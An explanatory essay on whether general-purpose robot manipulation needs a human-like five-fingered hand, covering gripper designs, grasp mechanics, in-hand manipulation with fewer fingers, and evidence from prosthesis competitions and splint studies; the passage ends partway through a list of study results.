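# Does general-purpose robot manipulation need a human-like five-fingered hand?

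## What does it mean to say that a robot needs a human-like hand?

A robot arm acts on objects through its end effector, the part at the end of the arm, which can be a suction cup, a gripper, a hand or a tool bolted straight onto the arm. Most end effectors in use today look nothing like a human hand. Some makers of humanoid robots (machines with roughly a person's body plan) hold that a robot meant to do most manual work must have a human-like hand, with jointed fingers and a thumb. Other roboticists think simpler devices can do that work, or enough of it to be useful. The two groups disagree about hardware and, often without noticing, about what "need" and "general-purpose" mean.

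A hand using a cordless drill has to hold the handle steady against the tool's weight and the twist of its motor while pulling the trigger. *Functional Eigen-Grasping Using Approach Heatmaps* (2024) calls this combination functional grasping.

A parallel-jaw gripper has two flat fingers that move towards and away from each other. It can grip the drill by the handle and lift it, but then has no finger free to pull the trigger. Two flat pads also hold a rounded handle poorly once the bit bites and starts to twist the drill. Mykhailyshyn, Domae and Harada (2026), in *ARTiS*, write that engineers rarely use two-finger grippers to hold tools because they lack stability. The standard industrial solution is to fix the tool rigidly to the arm or fit a tool changer, a coupling that lets the arm swap one end effector for another (formally an "automatic end-effector exchange system" in ISO's *Robots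 for industrial environments*). Engineers can also redesign the tool. *Designing a Mechanical Tool for Robots with 2-Finger Parallel Grippers* (2019) describes a mechanical hand tool that a parallel-jaw gripper can pick up and work without a power or vacuum supply. So a robot with a simple end effector can put up the bracket, but it needs a tool attached to its arm or designed for its gripper rather than an ordinary drill.

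Mykhailyshyn and colleagues built a three-finger gripper for hand tools, with the dismantling of car air-conditioning units as the test case. Its palm is a bag of glass granules. The arm presses the palm onto the tool, a pump sucks out the air, the granules lock around the handle, and the fingers close on the rest. The gripper grasped, drilled with and released a 0.28 kg drill in all 30 trials. It also lifted a 1.04 kg drill in all 30 trials, but lost its hold in all 30 trials that required using that drill. Vibration packed the granules closer together, so the palm came away from the handle and left the fingers with the whole load, which they could not carry.

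A five-fingered hand can copy what the worker does. *TypeTele* (2025), a system for teleoperation (a person controlling a robot directly, often to record examples for training), includes the drill grip in its library of hand postures. The thumb pinches against the tips of the middle and ring fingers, and the raised index finger then presses. In the robot trials of *Learning Granularity-Aware Affordances from Human-Object Interaction for Tool-Based Functional Dexterous Grasping* (2024), a robot hand pressed the drill's button with its index finger while its other fingers held the handle. *IM-ENGINE* (2026) requires this kind of grip, counting a simulated drill grasp as usable only if the index finger is on or right beside the trigger and the other fingers are around the handle. A gripper that pulled the trigger with some other part would fail that test even if it drilled well.

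### From suction cup to five fingers

The suction cup, which holds an object by one surface, is one of the simplest end effectors. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that soft shipping packages and suction cups have developed together, so that a cup now picks up such a package faster than anything else. Parallel-jaw grippers date from the mid-1960s and, according to Brooks, are still the dominant form of robot hand. One German company, Schunk, sells more than 1,000 varieties.

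Engineers compare these devices by their degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a joint, a hand or a held object can move. A parallel-jaw gripper has one, since it only opens and closes. A hand can have fewer actuators (motors or other devices that drive motion) than degrees of freedom, in which case some of its joints move only together, or only when an object pushes on them. The three-fingered BarrettHand has eight degrees of freedom and four motors. The five-fingered Shadow Dexterous Hand has 24 degrees of freedom, 20 of them controllable. Both sets of figures come from *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* by Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues (2025), who count at least 20 degrees of freedom in the human hand, four for each finger, or 24 with the small movements of the palm. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* gives 27. The exact number matters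 less than how greatly hands of similar appearance can differ on this measure. In *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* (2026), the robotics researcher Chris Paxton lists several commercial hands with only six driven degrees of freedom, and one, the Sharpa Wave, with 22.

Extra degrees of freedom can help a hand to hold an object and to move it. A grasp has force closure when its contacts can resist a push or twist in any direction, which is roughly what holding a running drill requires. In-hand manipulation means moving an object relative to the hand while holding it, as when a worker grabs the drill by its body and shifts it until the index finger reaches the trigger. A robot that can't do this can put the drill down and pick it up again, or it can rely on external contact, using a table, a wall or a second hand in place of an extra finger. In one test of the 2019 gripper tool, the robot could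 not pick the tool up ready for use, so it passed the tool from one gripper to the other to correct its hold.

### The features inside "human-like"

A human-like, or anthropomorphic, hand has four jointed fingers and an opposable thumb, with roughly human size and proportions. An opposable thumb can press against the other fingers from the far side of an object. The thumb counts as a finger, and Fabisch and colleagues number the fingers from the thumb (1) to the little finger (5). The robot maker Boston Dynamics designed a hand with two fingers and a thumb for its Atlas humanoid, so that hand has three fingers.

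People who hold up the human hand as a model usually mean more than this outline, including joints that move independently, soft flesh, and skin that can feel. *Doing More with Less* (Shin and Jung, 2026) lists five requirements for a human-like robot hand: many degrees of freedom, high force, durability, rich sensing, and human shape and size. These requirements conflict. Fitting more motors into a fixed volume means using smaller ones, which produce less force and shed heat less well. Builders therefore have to choose among the features, and their choices have varied widely.

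Shin and Jung's own hand has five slender fingers of human proportions, but it has no touch sensors and its joints have very little independent movement, because a single motor drives all three joints of each finger. Springs hold the two outer joints straight while the finger swings in from its base. When the first segment meets an object and stops, the motor keeps turning, overcomes the spring at the next joint and bends the finger further, so the finger wraps around the object without a computer controlling its shape. People wearing sensor gloves used a pair of these hands to pick up a smartphone and plug in its charging cable, to unpack and repack a box, and to cut and tie cord.

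Other designs copy some features of the human hand but not its number of fingers or its size. The Atlas hand has touch sensors in its fingertips and an opposable thumb, but only three fingers. Fukaya, Ummadisingu and colleagues (2022), in *F3 Hand*, copied the movements of the human thumb and index finger and left out the other three fingers. According to Paxton, the LEAP v2 hand is adaptable enough to turn objects in its grasp but is much bigger than a person's hand. Softness doesn't require a particular number of fingers either. The three-finger drill gripper has a soft palm filled with granules, and in Mykhailyshyn and colleagues' tests with screwdrivers, that palm supplied on average more than 90% of the hold, a contribution that the number of fingers doesn't reflect.

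Even people cannot move each joint of the hand separately. Fabisch and colleagues note that bending one finger tends to move its neighbours too, and more so as the force rises. Ingenia's *Hands as machines* describes the Shadow hand as a close copy of the human hand in size, shape and function, but the robot hand leaves out some of the thumb's more complex movements because its makers thought the gain too small for the effort.

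All this makes evidence about hands easy to misread. If a robot with soft, touch-sensitive, five-fingered hands outperforms one with a bare metal gripper, the advantage may come mostly from the softness and touch sensing rather than the number of fingers. Shin and Jung point out that results also depend on the arm, coordination between arms, perception and decision-making. In their own demonstrations, a person supplied the perception, decisions and coordination.

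Apart from grip, likeness to a human hand may also matter for how the robot learns. Many newer robots run on a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements. According to Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, a person usually teleoperates the robot through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds, repeats it hundreds of times, and engineers train a neural network to mimic the recordings. If the recordings show a bare human hand instead, someone has to convert its motion into joint commands for the robot hand, which is called retargeting. Shin and Jung's glove does this live. Six sensors track the operator's hand, and the software extracts only the finger rotations that the robot's few motors can reproduce. The differences in shape, movement and sensing between a person and the robot that learns from them are together called the embodiment gap. This gap is wide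 for a two-finger gripper and narrower for a five-fingered hand without touch sensing.

### What "general-purpose" and "need" can mean

In the loosest sense, a general-purpose robot is one that can do most manual tasks, by number. Figure, an American company that builds humanoid robots, comes close to this definition when it promises a product for "the widest possible range of tasks in the workforce". A robot can meet this standard and still be unable to do some tasks, and whether it meets the standard depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Fukaya and colleagues' two-fingered gripper picked up all 82 objects in a standard test set, down to washers 6.4 mm across, so two fingers seem general enough if the tasks are all picking things up. A list of things to use would be harder. The three-finger gripper handled the heavy drill easily but had trouble drilling with it. Paxton thinks the work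 that suits simple grippers, such as moving small, light objects from place to place, is a minority of what people would want a robot to do.

A stricter reading is that the robot can do every manual task a person can. Brooks thinks the humanoid companies are promising this, and he judges them by fifteen challenges from Holson that any eight-year-old could do. One is to hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and another is for the robot to clean peanut butter off its own hand. Under this reading, the claim is false if there is even one manual task that a person can do and the robot can't.

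On the remaining reading, a general-purpose robot could be a drop-in replacement for a person in any manual job, taking over the job with no change to tools, workplace or procedure (Brooks calls this "plug compatible"). This standard is different from being able to do every task. A robot with a powered screwdriver on its wrist might drive every screw that a fitter can, but it is not a drop-in replacement for the fitter because its owner has had to change the tools.

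"Need" can also mean several things. In the strongest sense, the work is physically impossible with any other end effector, however good the control. A single counterexample refutes that claim for a given task. In a weaker sense, other end effectors could do the work but not practically, because they would be too slow, drop too many things, or take weeks of engineering for each new task. Fabisch and colleagues start from an idea of this kind, that a hand capable of more kinds of movement should require less task-specific engineering for each skill. "Need" can also mean that the alternatives work well but cost more, once the buyer has paid for special tools, a rearranged workplace and separate training data. Whether that is true can change from year to year. The weakest claim is that a human-like hand is merely useful, which is much easier to accept but gives no one a reason to wait for such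 hands before automating anything.

Whether the bracket job needs a human-like hand depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to get a screw into a wall, no robot needs five fingers, since a powered driver on a tool changer will do. If the robot has to use the fitter's own drill, it needs one part to hold the handle and another to pull the trigger, but these need not belong to a human-like hand. The method in *Functional Eigen-Grasping* covers multi-fingered hands of both human-like and other shapes. If the robot takes over the fitter's whole day, it must also handle the tape measure, the wall plugs, the box of loose screws and whatever the next customer has broken. There may well be an attachment for each item, but one good human-like hand could be cheaper than buying, carrying, swapping and programming them all. It almost certainly isn't cheaper on a production line that drives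 the same screw all day, but it might be for someone who repairs a different house each morning, even if no single task requires it.

### Who holds which view

One argument for a human-like hand is that people have built tools, doors, packaging and workplaces around their own hands, so a robot with similar hands could use them as they are. Another is that such a robot could learn from the enormous supply of recordings of people. Figure combines both in its goal of a robot that can "perform human-like tasks and learn directly from people". Elon Musk wants Tesla's Optimus humanoid to do the things a human can do, and in an interview quoted in *The forearm is the new hand* he estimated that the hand is roughly half of the robot's electromechanical engineering. Paxton accepts that one-degree-of-freedom grippers do an incredibly wide range of tasks, but says that turning objects in the hand, handling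 long or thin things robustly and using tools designed for people all call for more capable hands. A speaker in Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that studying the human hand shows "why you need four fingers and a thumb".

The case against human-like hands is that simple end effectors already do most of the handling that robots do, and that each added finger makes a hand more expensive, harder to control and more prone to breaking. Where a gripper falls short, an engineer can often change the tool, the package or the procedure for less than the price of a better hand. Alex Owen-Hill (2015), in *How Many Fingers Do You Really Need for a Robot?*, advises giving a robot as many fingers as the task requires "and no more". The post appeared on the blog of Robotiq, which sells grippers and so has a commercial interest in the question, as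 Figure and Tesla do with their humanoids. Boston Dynamics' engineers gave a similar reason for stopping at three fingers, and Fabisch and colleagues, who have no competing product, conclude that five-fingered hands are not necessary for all tasks. Brooks, whose current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, expects that in fifteen years many of the machines people call humanoids will have parallel-jaw grippers, and some will have suction cups. Brooks agrees with the humanoid companies that a robot able to step into any manual job with nothing changed around it would have to be as good as a person at manipulation, but objects that nobody will build one soon and that much useful work doesn't require it.

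## What does each extra finger let a hand do?

Engineers can address some of this disagreement by calculating how many fingers a hand needs to hold an object firmly, and how many it needs to turn the object in any direction without dropping it. For ideal fingers, neither number is five. But real fingers slip, have limited reach and get in each other's way, and most of the mechanical case for a fourth and fifth finger rests on these limitations.

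### Holding an object still

A fingertip can push on a surface and, with friction, drag it sideways, but it can't pull it. The movements it can resist depend on the type of contact. In *Articulated Hands*, an early paper on dexterous robot hands, Salisbury and Craig (1982) sorted contacts by the movement each one leaves free. A frictionless point can only push straight into the surface. A hard point with friction, such as a pencil tip on wood, also stops the surface from sliding sideways, but the object can still swivel about the tip. A soft fingertip flattens into a patch that resists swivelling as well. Hands depend heavily on friction. Without it, a hand would generally need seven contacts to immobilise an object, and no number of contacts could twist a smooth cylinder about its axis.

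A ruler held between two pencil tips, one pressing on each face, resists pushes from every side and most twists. But a light tap on one end sets it swinging about the line that joins the tips, and squeezing harder doesn't help. The twisting effect of a force about a line is the force multiplied by its distance from that line, and both pencils press at points on the line, where the distance is zero. Two hard contacts can therefore resist only five of the six independent pushes and twists, so the grasp lacks force closure, which requires resisting all six.

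Two soft pads cure this because most of each contact patch lies off the line. Chavan-Dafle, Holladay and Rodriguez (2018), in *In-Hand Manipulation via Motion Cones*, give the greatest twist that a round pad can resist as

r × c × μ × N,

where r is the radius of the patch, μ the coefficient of friction, N the squeezing force, and c a factor of about 0.6 when the pressure is even. Take a patch 10 mm in radius, a friction coefficient of 0.5, and a squeeze of 45 newtons, the force they used in one set of tests. Each pad then resists 0.135 newton-metres and the pair resists 0.27. One of their test objects, a 202 g aluminium bar, exerts a twist of about 0.04 newton-metres when the gripper holds it 20 mm from its middle, so pads like these would keep it level easily. They would not cope with a tool that meets real resistance. A push of 3 newtons (roughly the weight of a 300 g object) at a distance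 of 10 cm from the pads is enough to turn them.

The pads also have to carry the object's weight with the same friction. In the model that Chavan-Dafle and his colleagues use, the square of the fraction of sliding resistance in use plus the square of the fraction of twisting resistance in use cannot exceed one. A pad using 80% of its sliding resistance therefore has only 60% of its twisting resistance left.

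A third hard contact uses leverage instead. Placed off the line between the other two, it can resist the swing about that line that they can't stop. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a fingertip can push at up to about 27° from straight in before it slips, and three fingertips hold an object only if they can press against one another within that limit. Three tips spaced evenly round a jar lid can do this, but three on the same side push the lid away, and three in a straight line still let it swing. Three well-placed hard contacts supply nine components of force in total. Six balance outside pushes and twists, and the other three are different ways of squeezing the object, which keep the tips from slipping.

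### Moving the object without letting go

To use a tool, a hand often has to move it within the grasp as well as hold it. Salisbury and Craig started from mobility, M, the number of independent movements left in the hand and the object taken together. Every joint adds one. Every hard contact with friction adds three, for the ways the object can swivel on the fingertip. Each finger after the first also closes a loop that runs from the palm out along one finger, through the object and back along another, and each closed loop takes away six. For k fingers with j joints each,

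M = k(j + 3) − 6(k − 1).

Three fingers with three joints each give 3 × 6 − 6 × 2 = 6, which is enough to shift an object in all three directions and turn it about all three axes. If the motors lock all nine joints, only the contacts count, and the sum becomes 9 − 12 = −3. A negative result means the object can't move and the fingers have forces to spare, which here are the same three ways of squeezing as before.

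Two fingers with three joints each also give 6, since 2 × 6 − 6 = 6, but the fingertips can move the object in only five independent ways. The sixth movement is the ruler's swing, which no joint drives and which remains possible even when every joint is locked. Salisbury and Craig give the example of a rod with a ball-and-socket joint at each end. The mechanism has a mobility of six, but one of the six is the rod spinning about its own length, which doesn't move the parts at either end. In a two-finger grasp, the object takes the place of the rod.

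They therefore set two conditions for a hand. With its joints free, it had to be able to move the object in all six ways, and with its joints locked, it had to hold the object completely still. They checked 600 designs with up to three fingers and up to three joints per finger, and 39 passed. They rejected 33 of those because they relied on slippery point contacts, which can't twist a ball or a cylinder. From the remaining six, they chose a design with three fingers of three joints each, which touches the object with its fingertips, and built it as the Stanford-JPL hand. Since they already had designs that worked, they didn't examine four or five fingers. The calculation shows that three fingers are enough in principle, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from more.

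Rearranging the formula to M = 6 + k(j − 3) shows that the effect of adding fingers depends on how many joints each finger has. With three joints per finger, M is 6 however many fingers there are, so a fourth or fifth finger adds no new way of moving the object (a rigid object has only six). With four joints per finger, as in the human hand, each finger adds one to M, but the extra movement only lets that finger change its posture while its tip stays in place. With two joints per finger, extra fingers reduce the ways the hand can move the object. Three fingers leave three movements and five leave only one, because each added fingertip constrains the object more than the finger's joints free it.

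Jointed fingers also have the advantage of being small, which the count does not reflect. Salisbury and Craig point out that the last movements of an assembly task are often less than 1 cm and 20°, and that robots with simple grippers make them with arm joints designed to sweep half a metre or more. Fingers can make such movements, and control the forces involved, without moving the whole arm.

### Changing grip partway

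This arithmetic assumes that the fingertips stay where they are on the object, which they can't do for long. Someone unscrewing a jar lid with the fingertips can turn it only partway before needing a new hold. Finger gaiting means lifting one finger and placing it elsewhere on the object while the others hold, then doing the same with the next finger, so that the grip moves around the object.

A fourth finger helps with gaiting, in which some fingers hold an object while others lift and move to new positions. When a hand with three hard fingertips lifts one, the object can rotate about the line between the other two. A fourth finger prevents this by keeping three fingertips in contact. The benefit is smaller with soft fingertips, since two soft pads can resist a modest twist, and it mostly disappears if the object is resting on the palm or a table. Four fingers can also work as two opposed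 pairs, one holding while the other moves. Fabisch and colleagues favour this layout for gaiting because it needs fewer motors than a five-fingered hand and because opposed pairs obstruct each other less than fingers side by side.

More contacts also limit how far a hand can move an object, because the object can only go where every finger touching it can follow. Fabisch and colleagues cite an experiment in which people moved circular objects with their fingertips. The objects travelled and turned further with two or three digits in contact than with more. A hand that turns objects well may therefore keep some of its fingers off the object much of the time.

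### Getting by with fewer fingers and motors

The oldest way for a simple hand to get round these limits is to use its surroundings as an extra finger. An object held between two flat pads can slide in two directions and turn, all in the plane of the pads, but the gripper's one motor can't produce any of these movements. Chavan-Dafle and his colleagues had the robot's arm produce them by pressing the held object against a fixed feature beside the robot, so that the object slipped between the pads. The difficulty is getting it to slip at the pads but not at the fixed feature. For any given push, the object can move in a certain set of directions without slipping against the fixed feature. They call this set the motion cone. They calculated these cones, checked one of them with 2,000 real pushes, and wrote a planner that strings pushes together. In one test the robot used one fixed feature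 to shift a block 15 mm one way and 13 mm another while turning it through 45°. Planning this took 0.67 seconds, against nearly five hours for an older method that also allowed slipping at the fixed feature.

Fabisch and colleagues list this result as three degrees of freedom from two fingers and one actuator. That count describes the gripper fairly, but it leaves out the arm's motors, which produced every useful movement. *Development of a Novel Impedance-Controlled Quasi-Direct-Drive Robotic Hand* (2024) makes this objection and offers an alternative in which the fingers push the object against the hand's own palm. The fingertips halve their stiffness in the squeezing direction so that the object can slide up between them, and gravity brings it back down. Teeple, Aktaş and colleagues (2022) built palms that vary their grip on the object resting on them, to allow movement in five degrees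 of freedom. The planner for the parallel-jaw gripper also needed the object's shape and mass, the grip force and the friction at every contact in advance, which is a reasonable requirement in a factory but much less so in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Even a crude gripper can use external contact to change its hold on an object. In *Extrinsic Dexterity*, Chavan Dafle, Rodriguez and colleagues programmed a gripper whose three rigid fingers share one motor to do this in twelve ways, including rolling the object down the fingers, pushing it against a fence, and throwing it up and catching it. Ten worked in all 50 trials. A throw with a mid-air flip worked 41 times, and a roll onto the table worked 34 times.

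Those numbers make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the team tuned each action by hand and a person usually put the object in its starting position before each trial. When the robot ran a long sequence of actions by itself, it succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts. Pushing a block round by 90° typically misplaced it by less than a millimetre, but the errors added up, and after eight or nine repeats the fingers had usually reached the edge of the block.

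The other way to simplify a hand is to use fewer motors than joints, as Shin and Jung's hand does, and let springs and contact with the object shape each finger. The fingers give way where rigid ones would push against each other, so the controller doesn't have to set every force precisely. *On Alternative Uses of Structural Compliance* (Chang, Gerez and colleagues, 2019) describes hands that work this way with a single actuator per finger. The drawback is that the controller can't command the joints directly, so it is hard to predict how the object will move when a motor turns.

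Minas Liarokapis and Aaron Dollar addressed that problem in *Combining Analytical Modeling and Learning to Simplify Dexterous Manipulation* (2019). A mathematical model describes how the hand and object settle together, and an automated rig collects large amounts of data on what really happens. Software groups similar movements and reduces each group to a few motion primitives, or ready-made patterns of motor commands. The robot can then manipulate an object with very little sensing. Fabisch and colleagues report that two of the hands in this work can move an object in all six degrees of freedom. One has three fingers and seven joints, the other has four fingers and eight joints, and each has four motors.

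Four motors can't move an object in six independent directions at once. They can cover all six over time, much as a driver can't slide a car sideways but can get it into a parking space by going forwards and backwards with the wheel turned. *Complex In-Hand Manipulation via Compliance-Enabled Finger Gaiting and Multi-Modal Planning* (Morgan, Hang and colleagues, 2022) explains how this works for a hand with four fingers in two opposed pairs. One motor closes both fingers of the first pair, a second turns that pair about the centre of the palm by up to 110°, and the other two motors drive one finger each.

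With four fingers working as two pairs, the hand can rotate an object in two basic ways. It can grip the object with the first pair and turn that pair, which spins the object about an axis straight out of the palm. It can also grip with the first pair and push with one of the other fingers, which tips the object about the line between the two gripping fingertips. Swinging about this line is a problem when only two fingers hold the object, but it is useful here. Rotations about these two axes can reach any orientation in at most three turns. For example, a quarter turn about the first axis, a quarter turn about the second and a quarter turn back about the first produce a quarter turn about the third axis. When the first pair reaches the end of its travel, the other two fingers hold the object while the first pair moves back to grip it again.

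The hand has no touch or joint sensors. A camera beside the robot tracks the object, and the software replans after every small step. Flexible joints absorb the errors at each change of hold. In tests, the second pair caught a cube every time, even when it was twisted by as much as about 29° from its expected position. The robot turned the cube to each of its six faces, finishing within 8° of the target each time. It turned a ball and a toy truck to the chosen orientation in all five trials, but succeeded in only three of five with a toy duck and two of five with a model rabbit, because the fingers got stuck behind the rabbit's ears. It was also slow, taking about two and a half minutes to turn the ball.

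Fabisch and colleagues also count this as six degrees of freedom, but it is five. Morgan and colleagues state that the hand can't shift an object along one of the three directions, because a single motor moves both fingers of the turning pair. The missing movement hardly matters in practice, since the arm can move the whole hand a centimetre to the side, but it counts against the claim that four motors in the hand can do everything.

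### Turning a pen to write

Picking up a ballpoint pen and writing with it is a good test of these options. Suppose a 14 cm pen lies flat on a table, and the robot picks it up from above by the middle. To write, the robot needs to hold it about 3 cm from the point, with the barrel sloping up past the hand. The pen therefore has to slide about 4 cm along its length and turn by about 60° relative to the fingers. Its roll about its own axis doesn't matter, because a ballpoint writes the same at any roll angle. So the task needs only two of the six possible movements, and both lie in the plane of a parallel-jaw gripper's pads.

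A gripper with a table can therefore do it by pushing the pen against a fixed block. The arm presses the point against the block until the gripper's pads have slid far enough along the barrel. It then lowers the tail onto the edge of the block so that the tail swings up and the point swings down, and the gripper tightens its hold. Gravity can also turn the pen, perhaps more easily, but it always leaves the longer part at the bottom. In the *Extrinsic Dexterity* trials, the gripper held one end of a long thin object loosely and lifted it, and the object swung upright in all 50 attempts. A gripper that did this while holding the pen near its point would end up with the pen upside down. One holding the other end would still have to move its grip down the barrel, and the tail would run into its palm.

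A robot with two grippers can hold the pen by the tail at a writing angle with one, close the other on the barrel near the point, and then let go with the first. *Dual-Arm In-Hand Manipulation and Regrasping Using Dexterous Manipulation Graphs* (2019) develops this idea, using a robot's second arm in place of fixed blocks. The robot then doesn't need to plan where to put the object down, and it can reach grips that it couldn't by pushing and pivoting alone.

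A three-finger hand can pinch the pen between two fingertips and use the third to push the tail up, as in the hinge movement above. Moving the grip along the barrel is harder because the fingers have to step towards the point one at a time, and each step leaves two contacts on a thin, round object. Once all three fingertips are in place, they hold the pen fully and can form the letters while the arm only moves along the line, whereas the grippers have to write with the whole arm.

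A five-fingered hand can pinch a pen between the thumb and middle finger and turn it with the index finger. The ring finger then steadies the barrel from below while the thumb and index finger move in steps towards the tip, and the tail comes to rest against the side of the hand. The hand does all this in the air, as a person does when picking up a pen.

| End effector | Steps after pick-up | Space and equipment | Likely failures |
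|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper and table | Slide, turn, tighten | A fixed edge, and room for the arm to manoeuvre round it | Grip too tight for the pen to slide, or loose enough to drop it |
| Two grippers | Tilt, take over, release | Both arms in the same small space | Grippers collide, or the second closes in the wrong place |
| Three-finger hand | Turn, then several finger steps | Room for the pen to swing | Pen swings loose when a finger lifts |
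| Five-fingered hand | Turn, several finger steps, settle the tail | Room for the pen to swing | Fingers block each other, or one lands in the wrong place |

The table is based on mechanics, not measurements, because none of the experiments above made this comparison. It suggests that the simple devices need fewer changes of contact and that the hands need less from their surroundings. The gripper isn't necessarily slower, given how long Morgan and colleagues' hand took to turn a ball. In a fixed workplace, most engineers would avoid the problem by storing the pen upright in a holder. According to *Extrinsic Dexterity*, manufacturers usually deal with regrasping this way, using special grippers, feeders and fixtures to present each part ready for use. The hands become more attractive when a robot on a ladder has to mark a shelf with a pencil, with no table in reach and its other arm holding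 the shelf.

### What is left for the fifth finger

By this count, a hand with hard fingertips needs three fingers to hold an object, a fourth to change its grip while keeping that hold, and a fifth to do something else at the same time, such as pull a trigger. The total of five assumes that the fingertips are hard and that the hand does all of this at once. If the fingertips are soft, or the palm takes part of the load, two contacts may be enough to hold the object, and the total falls to four. Most tasks also let the hand finish adjusting its grip before it operates anything, which lowers the total again.

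Each additional hard contact also adds three more ways to squeeze an object, so a five-fingered grasp can hold after one finger slips, and often after two, where a three-fingered grasp would fail. With more fingertips sharing the force, each can press more gently, which helps with a ripe tomato or a thin plastic cup.

Extra fingers also let a hand hold one thing while moving another, as when a person keeps a few screws in the palm with the ring and little fingers and feeds them out with the thumb and index finger. Fabisch and colleagues cite work in which more fingers helped a hand fit around several objects at once. In that work, the three-fingered BarrettHand could still reproduce ten of the twelve grasps that people used. A sixth finger can help too. People born with six fully working fingers on a hand can tie shoelaces with that hand alone, which most people can't do.

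The fifth finger adds no new direction of movement, and its position matters at least as much as its presence. On a human-like hand it stands in a row with three others, all facing a single thumb, so nearly every firm fingertip grip needs the thumb, which can rarely let go. Fabisch and colleagues raise the possibility of a hand with two opposable thumbs, and the four-finger hands with opposed pairs are already close to that. A second thumb would probably help more than a little finger in turning a grasped object, which supports adding fingers without arranging them like a human's.

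Even a five-fingered hand sometimes needs a table or wall to help it pick things up. People slide a coin or a card to the edge of a table because they can't get their fingers under it. Similarly, in *Dexterous Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Ungraspable Object via Extrinsic Dexterity* (2025), when a five-fingered robot hand can't pick up an object directly, it pushes the object to a wall or a table edge and lifts it from there.

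## What can people do with simplified hands or without touch?

Mechanics shows which movements a hand can make, but not how many of them everyday work requires. One way to find out is to watch people who have a hook, a splinted hand or numb fingertips. They still have a human brain, so any task they can do doesn't strictly require what their hand lacks. This evidence may make simple devices look more capable than they are, because people compensate with their other hand, the rest of their body and careful planning. It may also understate what a many-fingered robot hand could do, because people who wear a many-fingered prosthesis have only a few signals to control it with, whereas a robot's computer can drive every motor directly.

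### Hooks, grippers and hands in a race

The Cybathlon is an international competition in which people with disabilities use assistive devices for everyday tasks. In its arm-prosthesis race, competitors have eight minutes and must handle blue objects only with the prosthesis. Most teams enter motor-driven hands that respond to muscle signals in the remaining part of the arm, but body-powered devices, which the user works by pulling a cable with the shoulder, won in both 2016 and 2020. In *HANDSON Hand*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) attribute this to reliability, low weight and simple control.

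The 2016 winner was a hook-like gripper. Its user, Bob Radocy, founded a company that sells body-powered prostheses, and told Scientific American that his team wanted to copy "what the hand does, but not how the hand does it". The 2020 winner, the Maker Hand, was shaped like a human hand. CYBATHLON, the organiser, describes it as an open-source design that its maker 3D-printed from inexpensive materials. Although it had no wrist joint, Capsi-Morales, Piazza and colleagues found in *Functional assessment of current upper limb prostheses* (2023) that its user did best of all on the task meant to test the wrist. The two victories are better evidence for simple control than for hooks.

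For the October 2024 race, the organisers raised the number of tasks from six to ten without adding any time. They also restricted leaning and twisting, and they banned teams from changing parts of the prosthesis during the race, which had let users fit a different device for each task. Min Xu still won with a two-finger gripper. She moved her shoulder to control a motor that opened and closed the gripper, and tensed muscles in her forearm to control a second motor that turned the wrist. She completed nine of the ten tasks, including closing a zip, pulling out a nail with pliers and screwing a light bulb into a cramped holder.

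Amplitude's *Cybathlon 2024* (2024) lists Bionicohand, a five-fingered hand, as the runner-up. According to Hu and colleagues, who built the winning gripper, Bionicohand matched the gripper's score in qualifying in less time, skipping only a task in which the user has to find objects by feel inside a bag. In the final, its user lost points on that task and on the next one, guiding a wire loop along a bent wire. Xu put the last marble in place with ten seconds left. The result shows that one motor for the fingers and one for the wrist are enough for a wide range of household tasks, but it was too close to show which design is better. The team developed the winning gripper from one that finished eighth in 2020. Between the two races they improved the wrist, reshaped the fingertips and added a camera, but kept two fingers.

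The ranking changed when experts judged how well people used their devices instead of how fast they finished. Capsi-Morales and her colleagues had four certified observers watch video of 23 users from the 2016 and 2020 races and rate 22 aspects of how they gripped, held and released things. Commercial multi-fingered hands received the highest ratings. Two simple grippers in the 2020 race were rated one grade lower, mainly because their users were less capable at holding and releasing. These ratings reflect the user, the controls and the finish of the product together, so the gap doesn't show how much the extra fingers alone helped.

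Two teams at a 2016 competition used the same commercial five-fingered hand, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the controls matter. One user could switch between several grips and had a powered wrist. The other had a single grip and a thumb that turned only passively. The user with the single grip beat every other competitor at handling objects in different positions, while the user with several grips was among the slowest at the clothing task. Differences in skill may explain some of this, but most studies comparing multi-grip prosthetic hands with older single-grip ones on timed tests have found no difference.

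A likely reason is that wearers can't use most of what a complex hand can do. Sensors on the skin pick up only a few distinct muscle signals, so a hand with five motorised fingers is limited to a short list of preset grips. Some of these hands are also weak. In the focus groups of *What do users and their aiding professionals want from future devices*, one user complained that a multi-fingered hand lacked the strength for fine grips because its thumb got pushed aside. Others lack a basic grip. *Toward Cyborg* describes a five-fingered prosthesis that can't pinch an object between the thumb and the side of the index finger, a grip that accounts for about 20% of daily activities.

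Better connections to the nervous system may change this. *From Lab to Living Room* (Lerner, September 2026) reported the first home trial of a University of Utah system that links a motorised arm directly to the user's nerves. Until wearers can control each finger at will, races between prostheses will understate what a five-fingered hand could do on a robot.

### Splinted fingers and stiff wrists

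Splints avoid the control problem because the wearer keeps the nerves, muscles and skin of a healthy hand. *Is it Finger or Wrist Dexterity That is Missing* (Montagnani, Controzzi and Cipriani, 2015) used splints to compare four combinations of hand and wrist on the Southampton Hand Assessment Procedure, a timed set of everyday tasks. A hand that could only open and close, on a wrist that could bend, performed about as well as a hand with all 22 degrees of freedom on a wrist that couldn't bend.

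Most prostheses lack a powered wrist that bends, but most industrial robot arms can tilt and turn whatever is attached to the end of them. A robot with a plain gripper on such an arm therefore already has the movement that mattered most in this experiment.

In a follow-up, Montagnani, Controzzi and Cipriani (2016), in *Independent Long Fingers are not Essential for a Grasping Hand*, stopped the wrist from bending and varied only the hand. Ten people took the Southampton test in three conditions:

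- With all fingers free, they scored 97 on average.
- With the four fingers taped together and fixed to an aluminium frame, so that they bent only as a block against a movable thumb, they scored 95.5.
- With the whole hand splinted into a claw that could only open and close, they scored 91.3.

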